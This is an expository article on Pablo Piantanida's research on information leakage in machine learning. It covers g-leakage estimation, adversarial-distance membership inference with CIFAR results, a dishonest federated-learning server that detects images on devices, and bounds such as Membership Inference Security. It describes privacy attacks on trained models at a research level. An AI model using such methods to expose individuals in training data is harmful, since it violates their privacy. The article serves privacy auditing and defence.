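# Pablo Piantanida on privacy, information leakage and membership inference

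## Piantanida's research programme and the meaning of information leakage

Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist and machine learning researcher who directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS), a Montreal laboratory of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Part of his work concerns privacy in machine learning. A company that trains a model on medical records or private messages usually releases only the model or its answers, but someone who studies these may still learn something about the people in the data. Information leakage is what such an observer learns about data meant to stay private. Piantanida and his co-authors have tried to measure it, work out how bad it can get, and reduce it.

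Piantanida studied at the University of Buenos Aires, took a doctorate at Université Paris-Sud in 2007 and in the same year joined Supélec, an engineering school near Paris that is now part of CentraleSupélec. An older staff profile, CentraleSupélec's *Juan-Pablo Piantanida*, lists him as an associate professor of network information theory, the study of how much data several senders and receivers can pass through shared channels. He lists distributed compression, secret key generation, security and privacy among his earlier topics, and machine learning, computer vision and language processing as his current ones. In between, he was a visiting researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, in 2018 and 2019. Mila's profile page *Pablo Piantanida* now lists him as a full professor at Université Paris-Saclay and an associate academic member of Mila, with adjunct posts at McGill University and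 the École de technologie supérieure.

Piantanida's move from communication security to machine learning privacy was a smaller step than it looks, because the two problems are similar. Security in a communication network depends largely on what an eavesdropper can infer from the signals they can observe. Privacy in machine learning depends in much the same way on what an attacker can infer about the training data from a trained model.

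Piantanida says his current aim is to develop rigorous techniques, based on measures of information, for building safe and trustworthy AI systems. This work includes protecting privacy, catching a model's errors before anyone relies on them, detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output), and telling machine-written text from human text. He motivates the privacy work with embodied agents, which are AI systems that act in people's physical surroundings and pick up sensitive data about habits and conversations. He thinks protecting that data requires knowledge of fundamental limits, a certification process, and designs that restrict an agent to the data it needs.

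*Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, a 2026 position paper that Mila lists among Piantanida's publications, concerns the kind of evidence that certification needs. *Auditing large language models* (2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's properties or actions, assessing it and reporting the result to stakeholders. The position paper argues that the standard tools for evaluating language models are poorly suited to this purpose. For instance, a fixed list of prompts can make a model look more robust than it would be against a user who adapts from one message to the next. The paper calls for audit evidence that is dynamic, sensitive to context, aware of the auditor's budget, and reliable. To turn these four requirements into procedures, it divides an audit into four components: scope, interactor, evaluator and output.

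The argument covers audits of language models in general, but it also applies to privacy, because a failed attack is weak evidence of protection if a more persistent attacker would have succeeded. Class unlearning, where a developer tries to remove a classifier's ability to recognise one category, is a concrete example. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Piantanida and co-authors including Zahra Dehghani and Mohammadhadi Shateri point out that a model can pass the obvious test of unlearning, failing to recognise the category, while the category's structure survives in its representations, the internal vectors a neural network computes from its inputs. Their audit therefore tries to restore the category using only the unlearned model.

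### Members, attacks and access

A model learns from a training set, a collection of samples such as labelled images or patient records. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. Average loss is usually higher on new data than on the training data, and the difference is called the generalization gap. A model with a large gap overfits, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training samples that do not apply to other data. Overfitting is an obvious source of leakage, since differences in how the model behaves on its training samples can help an observer tell which samples were used in training.

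A membership inference attack is a rule that uses a model, called the target model, to guess whether a given sample was in that model's training set. Samples in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. One such rule relies on adversarial distance, the size of the change to an input that makes the model misclassify it confidently. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone is a member reveals that they have the disease. Attribute inference means guessing a private property of a person, such as identity, from a model or a representation. It can succeed even against people whose data the developer never held.

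How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Some black-box attackers can choose the inputs, while others have only input-output pairs that someone else collected.

### Guessing success and mutual information

Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an observer who sees a system's output can guess it correctly 75% of the time, whichever value it has. Without the output, the observer would be right 50% of the time. One measure of the leakage is this gain in guessing accuracy, which is 25 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

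Mutual information measures the same leak by the fall in uncertainty. Information theorists express uncertainty as entropy, which for a bit with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit. After the observer sees the output, the odds are 75 to 25 and the entropy is $H(0.75)\approx 0.81$ bits. The mutual information between secret and output is the difference, about 0.19 bits. If the secret bit is membership, the same numbers correspond to an attack that flags 75% of members (its true positive rate) and 25% of non-members (its false positive rate). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, is 75%.

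The two measures can disagree. Suppose a system reveals the bit half the time and otherwise outputs nothing. The observer is certain in half the cases and guesses blindly in the rest, so guessing success is again 75%, but the mutual information is now 0.5 bits. Or suppose 10% of people have an illness, and an app outputs "high" for 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. After a "high", the chance of illness is still only 25%, so the best guess is "healthy" whatever the app shows. Guessing success therefore stays at 90%, even though the mutual information is about 0.05 bits. The measures have to agree only when the mutual information is zero, because the output is then independent of the secret and nobody can use it to guess better.

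Differential privacy is a guarantee about a procedure and does not depend on what the observer believed beforehand. A procedure that adds randomness to its output is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's record never makes any set of outputs more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. A program that reports a person's true bit three times in four and the opposite bit otherwise fits this definition. Each report is three times as likely under one value of the bit as under the other, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. The system that reveals the bit outright half the time has no finite $\varepsilon$, because an output that reveals the bit is possible under only one value. An observer's average success is 75% against both systems, even though the second fully exposes half the people in it.

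### Weighing guesses by their value

Counting correct guesses treats all of them as equally useful. In the illness example an insurer might care far more about finding the ill than about confirming the healthy, and for that insurer the app does leak something. A measure called g-leakage, which Mário Alvim and colleagues introduced, takes this into account through a gain function $g(w,x)$: what the adversary earns by making the guess $w$ when the secret is $x$. The adversary's best expected gain before seeing any output is

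$$V_g(\pi)=\max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x),$$

where $\pi_x$ is the prior probability of the secret $x$. After seeing an output $y$, which the system produces from $x$ with probability $C_{xy}$, the adversary can choose a different guess for each output:

$$V_g(\pi,C)=\sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, C_{xy}\, g(w,x).$$

This quantity is the g-vulnerability, and g-leakage is the difference or ratio between it and its prior value. Suppose the insurer gains 10 for identifying an ill applicant and 1 for identifying a healthy one. Without the app, its best policy is to call everyone ill, for an expected gain of 1.0. With the app, it calls people ill on "high" and healthy on "low", which raises the expected gain to 1.32. The app therefore leaks a good deal to this insurer, even though it leaks nothing to an adversary who only counts correct guesses.

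With a gain of 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 for anything else, the measure reduces to the adversary's success at guessing the secret. Other gain functions describe an adversary who has several tries, benefits from a close guess, or wants only part of the secret.

### Estimating g-leakage from samples

The formulas require the probabilities $C_{xy}$, which an outsider rarely has. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Piantanida (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, estimated the g-vulnerability from examples of secrets and outputs alone. The older approach, counting how often each output follows each secret, becomes unreliable when there are many possible outputs, because most of them appear rarely or never in the sample. A learning algorithm can generalise from the outputs in the sample to similar ones. Training a neural network directly on the adversary's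 gain is difficult, though, because gain functions generally lack the smooth gradients that training needs, and each new adversary would need its own workaround.

They solve this by changing the data and leaving the learning algorithm alone. For every observed pair of secret $x$ and output $y$, and every possible guess $w$, they add $g(w,x)$ copies of the pair $(w,y)$ to a new training set. With 100 people in the illness example, the result is as follows.

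| App output | Ill | Healthy | Copies for "guess ill" | Copies for "guess healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| Low | 4 | 72 | 40 | 72 |

An ordinary classifier, which is trained to predict the most common label for each output, will now predict "ill" on "high" and "healthy" on "low", as the insurer should. Romanelli and colleagues proved that, in general, the g-vulnerability equals the ideal classifier's success rate on the transformed data multiplied by a constant. Any learning method that approaches the ideal classifier as it gets more data will therefore work. The last step is to run the trained classifier on fresh, untransformed samples and average its gain.

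The copying requires no access to the system, but large gains make the new training set very large. An investigator who can submit inputs can instead draw a guess with probability proportional to its expected gain, draw a secret that would reward that guess, feed the secret to the system, and record the guess with the output. This keeps the training set to a chosen size but adds sampling noise.

The team tested both versions on four systems, using neural networks and a simpler method, k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a sample by majority vote among the most similar ones. In one test the secret was a digit from 0 to 9, the output was one of 16,000 noisy values, and the adversary had two tries. An adversary guessing blindly would succeed 20% of the time, while the true g-vulnerability was 0.892. Counting would require estimating 160,000 probabilities from at most 50,000 training samples,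 and its estimates were much less precise than those of the learned classifiers.

In the location privacy test, the secret was which of 400 cells in San Francisco, each 250 metres wide, a user of the social network Gowalla had checked in from. A guess scored 4 points for the right cell, 2 for a cell next to it and 1 for a cell slightly further off. Counting was competitive here, as expected with only 400 possible outputs. Another test involved a hospital that publishes counts of heart patients by severity, with differentially private noise added. The adversary tried to tell whether the data included a particular patient, and a correct answer scored double if that patient's condition was serious.

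The remaining test shows most clearly why it helps to learn guesses instead of secrets. A program checks a 128-bit password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, so its running time reveals how far it got, even with random delays added. The attacker already knows six bits and wants the seventh. Predicting the whole password would require choosing among $2^{128}$ classes, but the gain function reduces the problem to two classes. The estimation error was small. Neural networks beat nearest neighbours in all four tests.

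In each test the researchers knew the true value and could check their estimate against it, but an auditor facing an unknown system cannot. Any error is likely to make the system look safer than it is, because the trained classifier is itself an attack. Its expected gain can at most equal the best adversary's, and a badly trained classifier will fall short. Romanelli and colleagues proved bounds on the error that hold for every distribution of the data, but they note that these bounds are generally loose.

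They also say the method would probably fail on a password checker that reveals only success or failure. The sample would almost never include a correct password, so the estimated vulnerability would be zero, even if the reward for a correct guess were large enough to make the true vulnerability non-negligible. An auditor needs a theoretical argument to rule out attacks better than the ones already tried. Piantanida's later work attempts such an argument with Membership Inference Security, a score for how far even the best possible membership inference attack falls short.

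## Detecting training data by how hard a sample is to misclassify

Most membership inference attacks need more than the target model. Some require samples whose membership the attacker already knows, and others require the attacker to train many models on similar data. Del Grosso, Jalalzai, Pichler, Palamidessi and Piantanida (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, proposed a score that an attacker can compute from the target model and the sample alone. The score is the sample's adversarial distance, which is how much the sample must be changed before the model misclassifies it. The idea is that members need larger changes than non-members.

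### Why members should be harder to misclassify

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. To make one, an attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Training has already lowered the loss on members of the training set, so raising it far enough should take a larger change to them than to other images. Del Grosso and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove it.

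They built the adversarial examples with Auto-PGD, an existing algorithm that repeatedly moves the image a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\left(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(y,g(x^{(k)})\big)\right).$$

Here $g$ is the target model, $y$ the image's true label, $\ell$ the loss, and $\eta^{(k)}$ the step size, which the algorithm adapts as it goes. The operation $P_S$ brings the result back into a set $S$ of allowed images. People who want to deceive a classifier keep $S$ small so that nobody notices the change. An attacker who only wants to measure the change has no such need, so the team allowed any change that kept the pixel values in their valid range. If $v$ is the total change, the attack flags the image as a member when

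$$\|v\|_p\ge\tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The main version uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack is white-box, because computing the gradients requires the model's parameters.

The attacker still has to choose the threshold $\tau$. For their accuracy figures, the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on samples of known membership, which an attacker without such samples could not do. Their other measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 50%.

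### Results on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

The team compared adversarial distance with four simpler scores. The first is the model's confidence, meaning the largest probability it gives to any class. The second is the loss, and the third is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, which should be near zero for samples the model has already fitted. The fourth, modified entropy, takes the true label into account:

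$$-(1-p_y)\log p_y-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\log(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on the true label, and grows large when the model is confident in a wrong one.

They also ran attacks that learn from known members and non-members. One, from Rezaei and Liu's *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), uses the outputs of the network's last layers. Another, from Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr's *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), combines those outputs with the loss, its gradients and the label.

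The researchers attacked four publicly available image classifiers that others had trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour images in 100 classes. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set 10,000. For each evaluation, they drew 10,000 members at random from the training set and used the whole test set as non-members. They repeated this 20 times with different members and averaged the results. The attacks that learn from known samples used 40% of these images for training and the rest for evaluation. The AUROC figures, in per cent, were as follows.

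| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 68.00 | 55.45 | 72.37 | 70.52 |
| Modified entropy | 77.11 | 59.10 | 76.87 | 74.21 |
| Loss | 76.69 | 58.66 | 72.57 | 70.85 |
| Gradient norm | 76.58 | 59.93 | 73.06 | 71.30 |
| Adversarial distance | 84.35 | 84.53 | 89.24 | 82.76 |
| Combined features (needs known members) | 80.33 | 87.51 | 84.52 | 79.38 |
| Intermediate outputs (needs known members) | 57.92 | 96.59 | 93.62 | 99.17 |

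Adversarial distance was by far the best of the scores that need no known members. It also beat the more demanding attacks on AlexNet. Del Grosso and colleagues say the same of ResNeXt, but there it was ahead only in accuracy, at 89.10% against 86.38% for the intermediate-outputs attack. The intermediate-outputs attack had the higher AUROC on ResNeXt and won on both measures on ResNet and DenseNet.

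An attacker who knows some of the training samples can combine several scores. The team trained a small neural network on six of them, including adversarial distance, and it reached an AUROC between 86% and 92% on every target with only 1,000 labelled samples.

On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the team tested only AlexNet. Adversarial distance reached an AUROC of 77.78% and an accuracy of 80.03%. No other attack exceeded about 60% on either measure.

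### How much comes from misclassified images

If the target model already misclassifies an image, no change is needed and the adversarial distance is zero. The attack therefore treats misclassified images as non-members, which most of them are, since models make more mistakes on new data. The authors mention this because it produces a visible jump in their results.

A much simpler attack uses the same fact: flag every correctly classified image as a member. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call it the gap attack, and its balanced accuracy is

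$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

Rezaei and Liu report training and test accuracy for three of the four CIFAR-100 models and for the CIFAR-10 model, which gives the following comparison (in per cent).

| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 92.48 | 43.87 | 74.31 | 85.12 |
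| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.80 | 74.14 | 60.83 | 85.45 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.98 | 82.83 | 58.58 | 82.63 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.80 | 77.22 | 57.29 | 80.03 |

So misclassified images explain a good part of the result on the badly overfitted AlexNet, but much less of it elsewhere. The loss attack was only about as accurate as the gap attack, at 74.14% on AlexNet and 61.29% on ResNet.

The advantage depends heavily on how one measures the change. With the $\ell_2$ norm (Euclidean distance), accuracy fell to 74.03% on AlexNet, slightly below the gap attack, and was only about 7 and 4 points above the gap attack on ResNet and DenseNet. This may help explain why an earlier attack by Rezaei and Liu did no better than chance on correctly classified images. It used the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the model's highest score. Rezaei and Liu also used a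 cruder search, and warned that a more accurate one might reveal more. Del Grosso and colleagues measured something slightly different, the change needed to make the model misclassify an image with high confidence.

### False alarms

In a second experiment, the team used all 60,000 images, chose the threshold on one part of them and tested it on the rest. On AlexNet, the false positive rate was 20.6% and the balanced accuracy 85.2%, so the true positive rate was $2\times85.2-(100-20.6)\approx91\%$. If an auditor applied this attack to 10,000 records, of which 100 were members, the attack would flag about 91 of the members and about 2,040 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 4% of the flagged records would be members.

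Rezaei and Liu had already complained that papers on membership inference hid this problem by testing on sets with at least as many members as non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, went further and argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

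Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack. The loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% against their CIFAR-10 model, but it was right about only 48% of the images it rated most likely to be members, the 1% with the lowest loss. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it recognises non-members much better than members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, at which the loss attack found no members.

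This happens because a model has low loss on easy images whether or not it trained on them, so no single threshold can separate members from non-members. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which the same team proposed, accounts for this by calibrating the score to each sample. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target, half with the sample in the training set and half without. They record each model's confidence $p$ in the correct label as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and fit a normal distribution to the values from each half. The score is the ratio between the likelihoods of the target model's value under the two distributions. With 256 shadow models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

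Adversarial distance also uses one threshold for all samples, so it may have the same weakness as the loss attack. Del Grosso and colleagues do not report a true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, and their curves use a linear scale, on which this region cannot be seen. Their other figures suggest that nearly all the information lies in whether a distance falls above or below a single cutoff. An attack that only answers yes or no has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy, and adversarial distance comes close to this on all four CIFAR-100 models. On AlexNet, the two figures are 84.35% and 85.12%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC is more than two points below the accuracy, which is possible only if the ranking on one side of the cutoff is worse than random. An auditor should not assume that a higher threshold would remove the false alarms and still detect a useful share of the members.

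### Later tests of the idea

The authors acknowledge some limits. They tested only two similar datasets because standard pretrained models were not available for others. They attacked only one trained copy of each architecture, and another training run might leak more or less. They also considered only models trained by a single party and attackers who did not observe the training.

During peer review they learned of concurrent work with a similar strategy. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, had measured how far samples lie from the decision boundary when the attacker sees only the predicted label, and also found that members lie further away. Their attack needs neither the model's parameters nor its confidence scores, so a developer cannot stop it by hiding or distorting the scores. However, it has to find the boundary by trial and error, and *OSLO* (2024)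 notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and still perform poorly at low false positive rates.

Xu and Tan (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, argue that much of the apparent success of such attacks comes from misclassified samples. They propose testing only on samples that the model classifies correctly, and found that most earlier label-only attacks then fail. The published figures allow a rough version of this test for adversarial distance. On AlexNet, the attack flags about 98% of the correctly classified members and 47% of the correctly classified non-members, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 84% on ResNet. By this estimate, the white-box attack still works on correctly classified samples, though with many false alarms. To adjust for how easy an image is to classify, Xu and Tan compare its distance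 with that of slightly shifted copies.

Jalalzai, a co-author of the original paper, tested adversarial distance again with Leluc and colleagues in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2022), with less success. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced Auto-PGD with FAB, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Accuracy was only 54%, compared with about 53% for the gap attack. They raised it to 57% with an alternative method, which adds up the rises and falls in the model's confidence along the path from the image to its adversarial example.

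Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, count the steps an algorithm needs to produce an adversarial example instead of measuring its distance from the original sample. In their white-box tests on CIFAR-100, boundary distance had an AUROC of about 66% on both ResNeXt and DenseNet, below the plain loss attack. Counting steps did slightly better than the loss attack. Neither team repeated the original test exactly, since one changed the algorithm and the other trained its own target models. Still, the large advantage reported in 2022 seems to depend on details of the set-up.

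Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared 15 attacks in 588 scenarios in *SoK* and concluded that some published rankings were quite misleading, because an attack's success can depend strongly on how far apart the samples in the test data are. They did not test adversarial distance.

LiRA remains the usual standard at very low false positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). The same paper says that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, where a white-box score beat the loss by 8 to 26 points of AUROC. But LiRA takes a lot of compute, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that the attacker must also know details of how the developer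 trained the target. Xue and colleagues needed about 33 milliseconds per image for their white-box attack and half an hour to train one shadow model. A score that takes little compute may still be useful for a first check, even if a low result is weak evidence about stronger attacks.

### Large language models

Del Grosso and colleagues did not study generative models, where membership inference has proved harder. Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on a small GPT-2 language model trained on the same text 20 times. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified only 1.4% of members.

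Large models make the task even harder, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons. The training sets are enormous, and a model may see each text only a few times, so a single text has little effect on it. Attackers also struggle to collect similar data for shadow models. Membership is less clear-cut, because a text outside the training set may share long passages with texts inside it. A paraphrase of a training text may reveal the same private facts, yet the usual definition counts it as a non-member. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) describes existing attacks on language models as varying in success. Researchers are still developing sound ways to test these attacks, as in the benchmark *CheckMIABench* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2.

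### A dishonest server in federated learning

An attacker who can interfere with training has a large advantage over one who can only observe it. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to many participants, who train it on their own devices and return only the updated parameters or gradients. The method has a reputation for privacy because the data never leave the devices. Many studies of its risks assume a server that follows the rules and only studies what it receives. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues reached an attack accuracy of 79.2% with such a server, and up to 87.3% with one that interfered over repeated updates.

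*Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli, Rey Vega and Piantanida, 2022) assumes that the server can send a participant any parameters. In the paper's example, the police have a photo of a kidnapping victim and ask a phone manufacturer which customer's device holds it. The server needs a copy of the sample it is looking for, but no other data. It must also know the participant's training settings, such as the batch size, which is plausible when the same company runs the server and supplies the app. The network must have at least two suitable layers with ReLU activations, which are very common and output zero for any negative input.

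Under these assumptions, the server needed only one round of training to tell whether an image was on the participant's device. The team ran 400 trials in each setting on four image datasets, with up to 8,192 images on the device, and the server made no mistakes. The method does not require overfitting, since the server never needs a fully trained model. The only errors came during preliminary tests, when the server reported an image as present because the participant held a duplicate or near-duplicate of it. The researchers found 14 exact duplicates this way in the CIFAR-100 training set and 82 in the training set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos.

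Pichler and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept. They did not try to hide it from the participant or study how a participant might detect it. They also did not test differential privacy, in which the participant would add noise before replying. They expect such noise to weaken the attack but also to reduce the model's performance, as it usually does.

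## How well the best possible membership attack can do

A better attack may succeed where another failed, so Piantanida and his co-authors have also studied the best attack theoretically possible. If that attack barely beats guessing, no attack can do better.

### The ideal attacker

*Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random member of the training set or a fresh sample from the same population. The attacker also receives the model's parameters and has to guess which kind of sample it is. The attacker knows how the data are distributed and how the developer trained the model, and has unlimited computing power. The best strategy is to compute the probability of membership from the parameters and the sample, then choose the likelier answer.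 No black-box attack can do better, because anyone with the parameters can compute the model's outputs.

Any attack amounts to a set $B$ of combinations of parameters and sample that it flags. Its true positive rate is the probability $P_1(B)$ of such a combination when the sample is a member, and its false positive rate is the corresponding probability $P_0(B)$ for a fresh sample. Balanced accuracy is therefore $\frac12+\frac12\left(P_1(B)-P_0(B)\right)$. The largest possible difference is called the total variation distance between the two distributions:

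$$\Delta=\max_B\left[P_1(B)-P_0(B)\right],\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

If $\Delta=0.2$, for example, no attack can be right more than 60% of the time. At $\Delta=0$ the parameters are independent of any single training sample, and at $\Delta=1$ the ideal attacker is always right.

Computing $\Delta$ requires the distribution of the parameters over all the training sets the developer might have drawn. Del Grosso and colleagues could work with this distribution directly for linear regression with 20 features and Gaussian noise. They simulated the ideal attacker 10,000 times for each size of training set, and its success rate fell towards 50% as the training set grew. The calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so they looked for bounds that depend on simpler quantities.

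### What the generalization gap reveals

One such quantity is the generalization gap. If the loss always lies between $-\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, and the expected gap is $G$, the ideal attacker's balanced accuracy is at least

$$\frac12+\frac{G}{4\,\ell_{\max}}.$$

Members and non-members can differ in average loss only if their losses follow different distributions, and an attacker who computes the loss can exploit that difference. Del Grosso and colleagues proved similar results for unbounded losses that rarely take large values.

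The bound can be quite weak. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the generalization gap of the overfitted AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is typical of its training procedure, the bound guarantees an accuracy of about 62%. Flagging every correctly classified image as a training member already achieves 74%.

A large gap can prove that a model leaks, but a small gap does not prove that it is safe. The paper's counterexample is a model that predicts a number. It returns the exact answer for every training sample and is off by about $D$ on everything else. The gap is $D$, which can be as small as one likes, yet an attacker who checks whether the error is exactly zero is always right. The gap is small only in absolute terms, since it equals the whole average error on new data, but the counterexample still holds.

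### What the parameters store

Mutual information gives a limit in the other direction. Let $T$ be the secret, $\theta$ the parameters and $S$ what the attacker already knows. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the best guess without the model succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$I(T;\theta\mid S)\ \ge\ p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the right-hand side is $1-H(p)$ bits. If the parameters reveal at most 0.19 bits about it, no attacker can guess it correctly more than about 75% of the time.

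The parameters cannot store more information about the secret than they store about the whole training set. Limiting this total therefore limits how well any attack can do, and the total also bounds the probability of a large generalization gap. But the team expects that removing only the information about the sensitive attribute would reduce performance less than limiting the total.

The result also covers attribute inference, which the team tested on PenDigits, a collection of digits that 44 people wrote on a tablet. They trained a small network to recognise the digits from the pen's movements, the number of strokes, the writing time and the writer's identity. The attacker knew everything about a training sample except the writer, so the attacker tried all 44 identities and chose the one that gave the highest model confidence, the lowest loss or the smallest gradient.

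Random guessing would be right about 2.3% of the time. With 100 training samples the attack did about 25 percentage points better than that. With 8,000 it was still right about twice as often as chance, although a simple membership attack on the same models did little better than guessing. So a model that seems safe from one attack may still be vulnerable to another. The set-up favoured the attacker, however, because the writer's identity was one of the model's inputs. The researchers also attacked only training samples, so they could not separate what the model had memorised about those samples from general links it had learned between people and their handwriting.

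### Membership Inference Security

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned the ideal attacker's success into a score, Membership Inference Security (MIS). It is also the subject of a doctoral thesis by Aubinais, whom Gassiat and Piantanida supervised. Suppose a share $\nu$ of the tested samples are non-members, and recognising a member counts $\lambda$ times as much as recognising a non-member. A perfect attack then scores $\nu+\lambda(1-\nu)$, and

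$$\mathrm{MIS}=\frac{\nu+\lambda(1-\nu)-\text{score of the best attack}}{\min(\nu,\ \lambda(1-\nu))}.$$

The numerator measures how far the best attack falls short of perfect performance, and the denominator measures the same shortfall for the best constant guess. MIS is 1 if no attack beats constant guessing and 0 if the best attack is always right. In the balanced case, with $\nu=\frac12$ and $\lambda=1$, MIS equals $1-\Delta$, so an MIS of 0.8 means the best attack has an accuracy of 60%. The examples below all use the balanced case.

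MIS depends on how strongly the parameters depend on one random training sample $z_1$. In terms of mutual information, measured in nats,

$$\mathrm{MIS}\ge 1-\sqrt{I(\theta;z_1)/2}.$$

For instance, an information content of 0.02 nats per sample guarantees an MIS of at least 0.9. Aubinais and colleagues warn that this bound is usually loose, so they also studied MIS directly for several types of training.

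### Why overfitted regression has no security

Consider an attack that flags a sample if its loss is at most $c$. If a share $\alpha$ of members have a higher loss than that, the attack misses them, and it wrongly flags any new sample with a loss of at most $c$. Hence

$$\mathrm{MIS}\le\alpha+P(\text{loss on a new sample}\le c).$$

Suppose the developer trains a regression model until its average training loss falls below a tiny value $\eta$. At most a share $\alpha$ of the training samples can then have a loss above $\eta/\alpha$, because otherwise the average would exceed $\eta$. The targets of new samples include random noise that the model could not have learned, so the probability that a prediction lands almost exactly on its target shrinks to zero with $\eta$. Both the share and this probability can therefore be made arbitrarily small, and MIS tends to 0.

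To illustrate this, the researchers trained a wide two-layer network on 1,000 noisy values of a sine function with 10-dimensional inputs. After 2,500 iterations, every training sample had a loss below $10^{-6}$, while almost none of the validation samples did. An attacker using that threshold would be right nearly every time, but would need to know roughly how long the training had lasted, because the threshold works only after about 2,000 iterations.

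The proof does not carry over to classification, because labels are not continuous and a classifier can have almost no loss on an easy image it has never seen. Aubinais and colleagues extended it only to a two-layer network that separates two classes, under strong assumptions about the data. The extended proof therefore does not cover image classifiers like those Piantanida's team attacked with adversarial distance.

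### Why averages become safer with more data

Many statistical estimates are functions of averages over the training set. One sample shifts an average of $n$ samples by order $1/n$, which is small compared with the order $1/\sqrt n$ by which the average varies from one training set to another. Aubinais and colleagues proved that for such estimates the attacker's advantage, $1-\mathrm{MIS}$, is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, provided the averaged quantities are partly continuous and have a finite third moment. Four times as much data therefore halves this limit. The constant depends on the data and the number of dimensions, and a developer will rarely know it.

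Linear regression shows both effects. With fewer samples than features, it fits the noisy training data exactly and MIS is 0. With more samples than features, its coefficients are functions of averages, and MIS rises towards 1 as the number of samples grows.

### A guarantee for discrete data

If the data can take only certain values, such as the possible rows of a table, there is a guarantee for every training procedure that depends only on how often each value occurs in the training set. This includes procedures that minimise average loss. The most such a procedure can reveal is the full table of frequencies. Faced with that table, the ideal attacker flags a sample if its value is more common in the training set than in the population. If value $k$ has probability $p_k$ and occurs $B_k$ times among the $n$ training samples, the lowest possible MIS is

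$$1-\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{B_k}{n}-p_k\right|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{C_K}{2\sqrt n},\qquad C_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

The constant $C_K$ measures how diverse the data are. It is largest when all $K$ values are equally likely, in which case it equals $\sqrt{K-1}$. To keep MIS at or above $1-t$, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\left(\frac{C_K}{2t}\right)^2.$$

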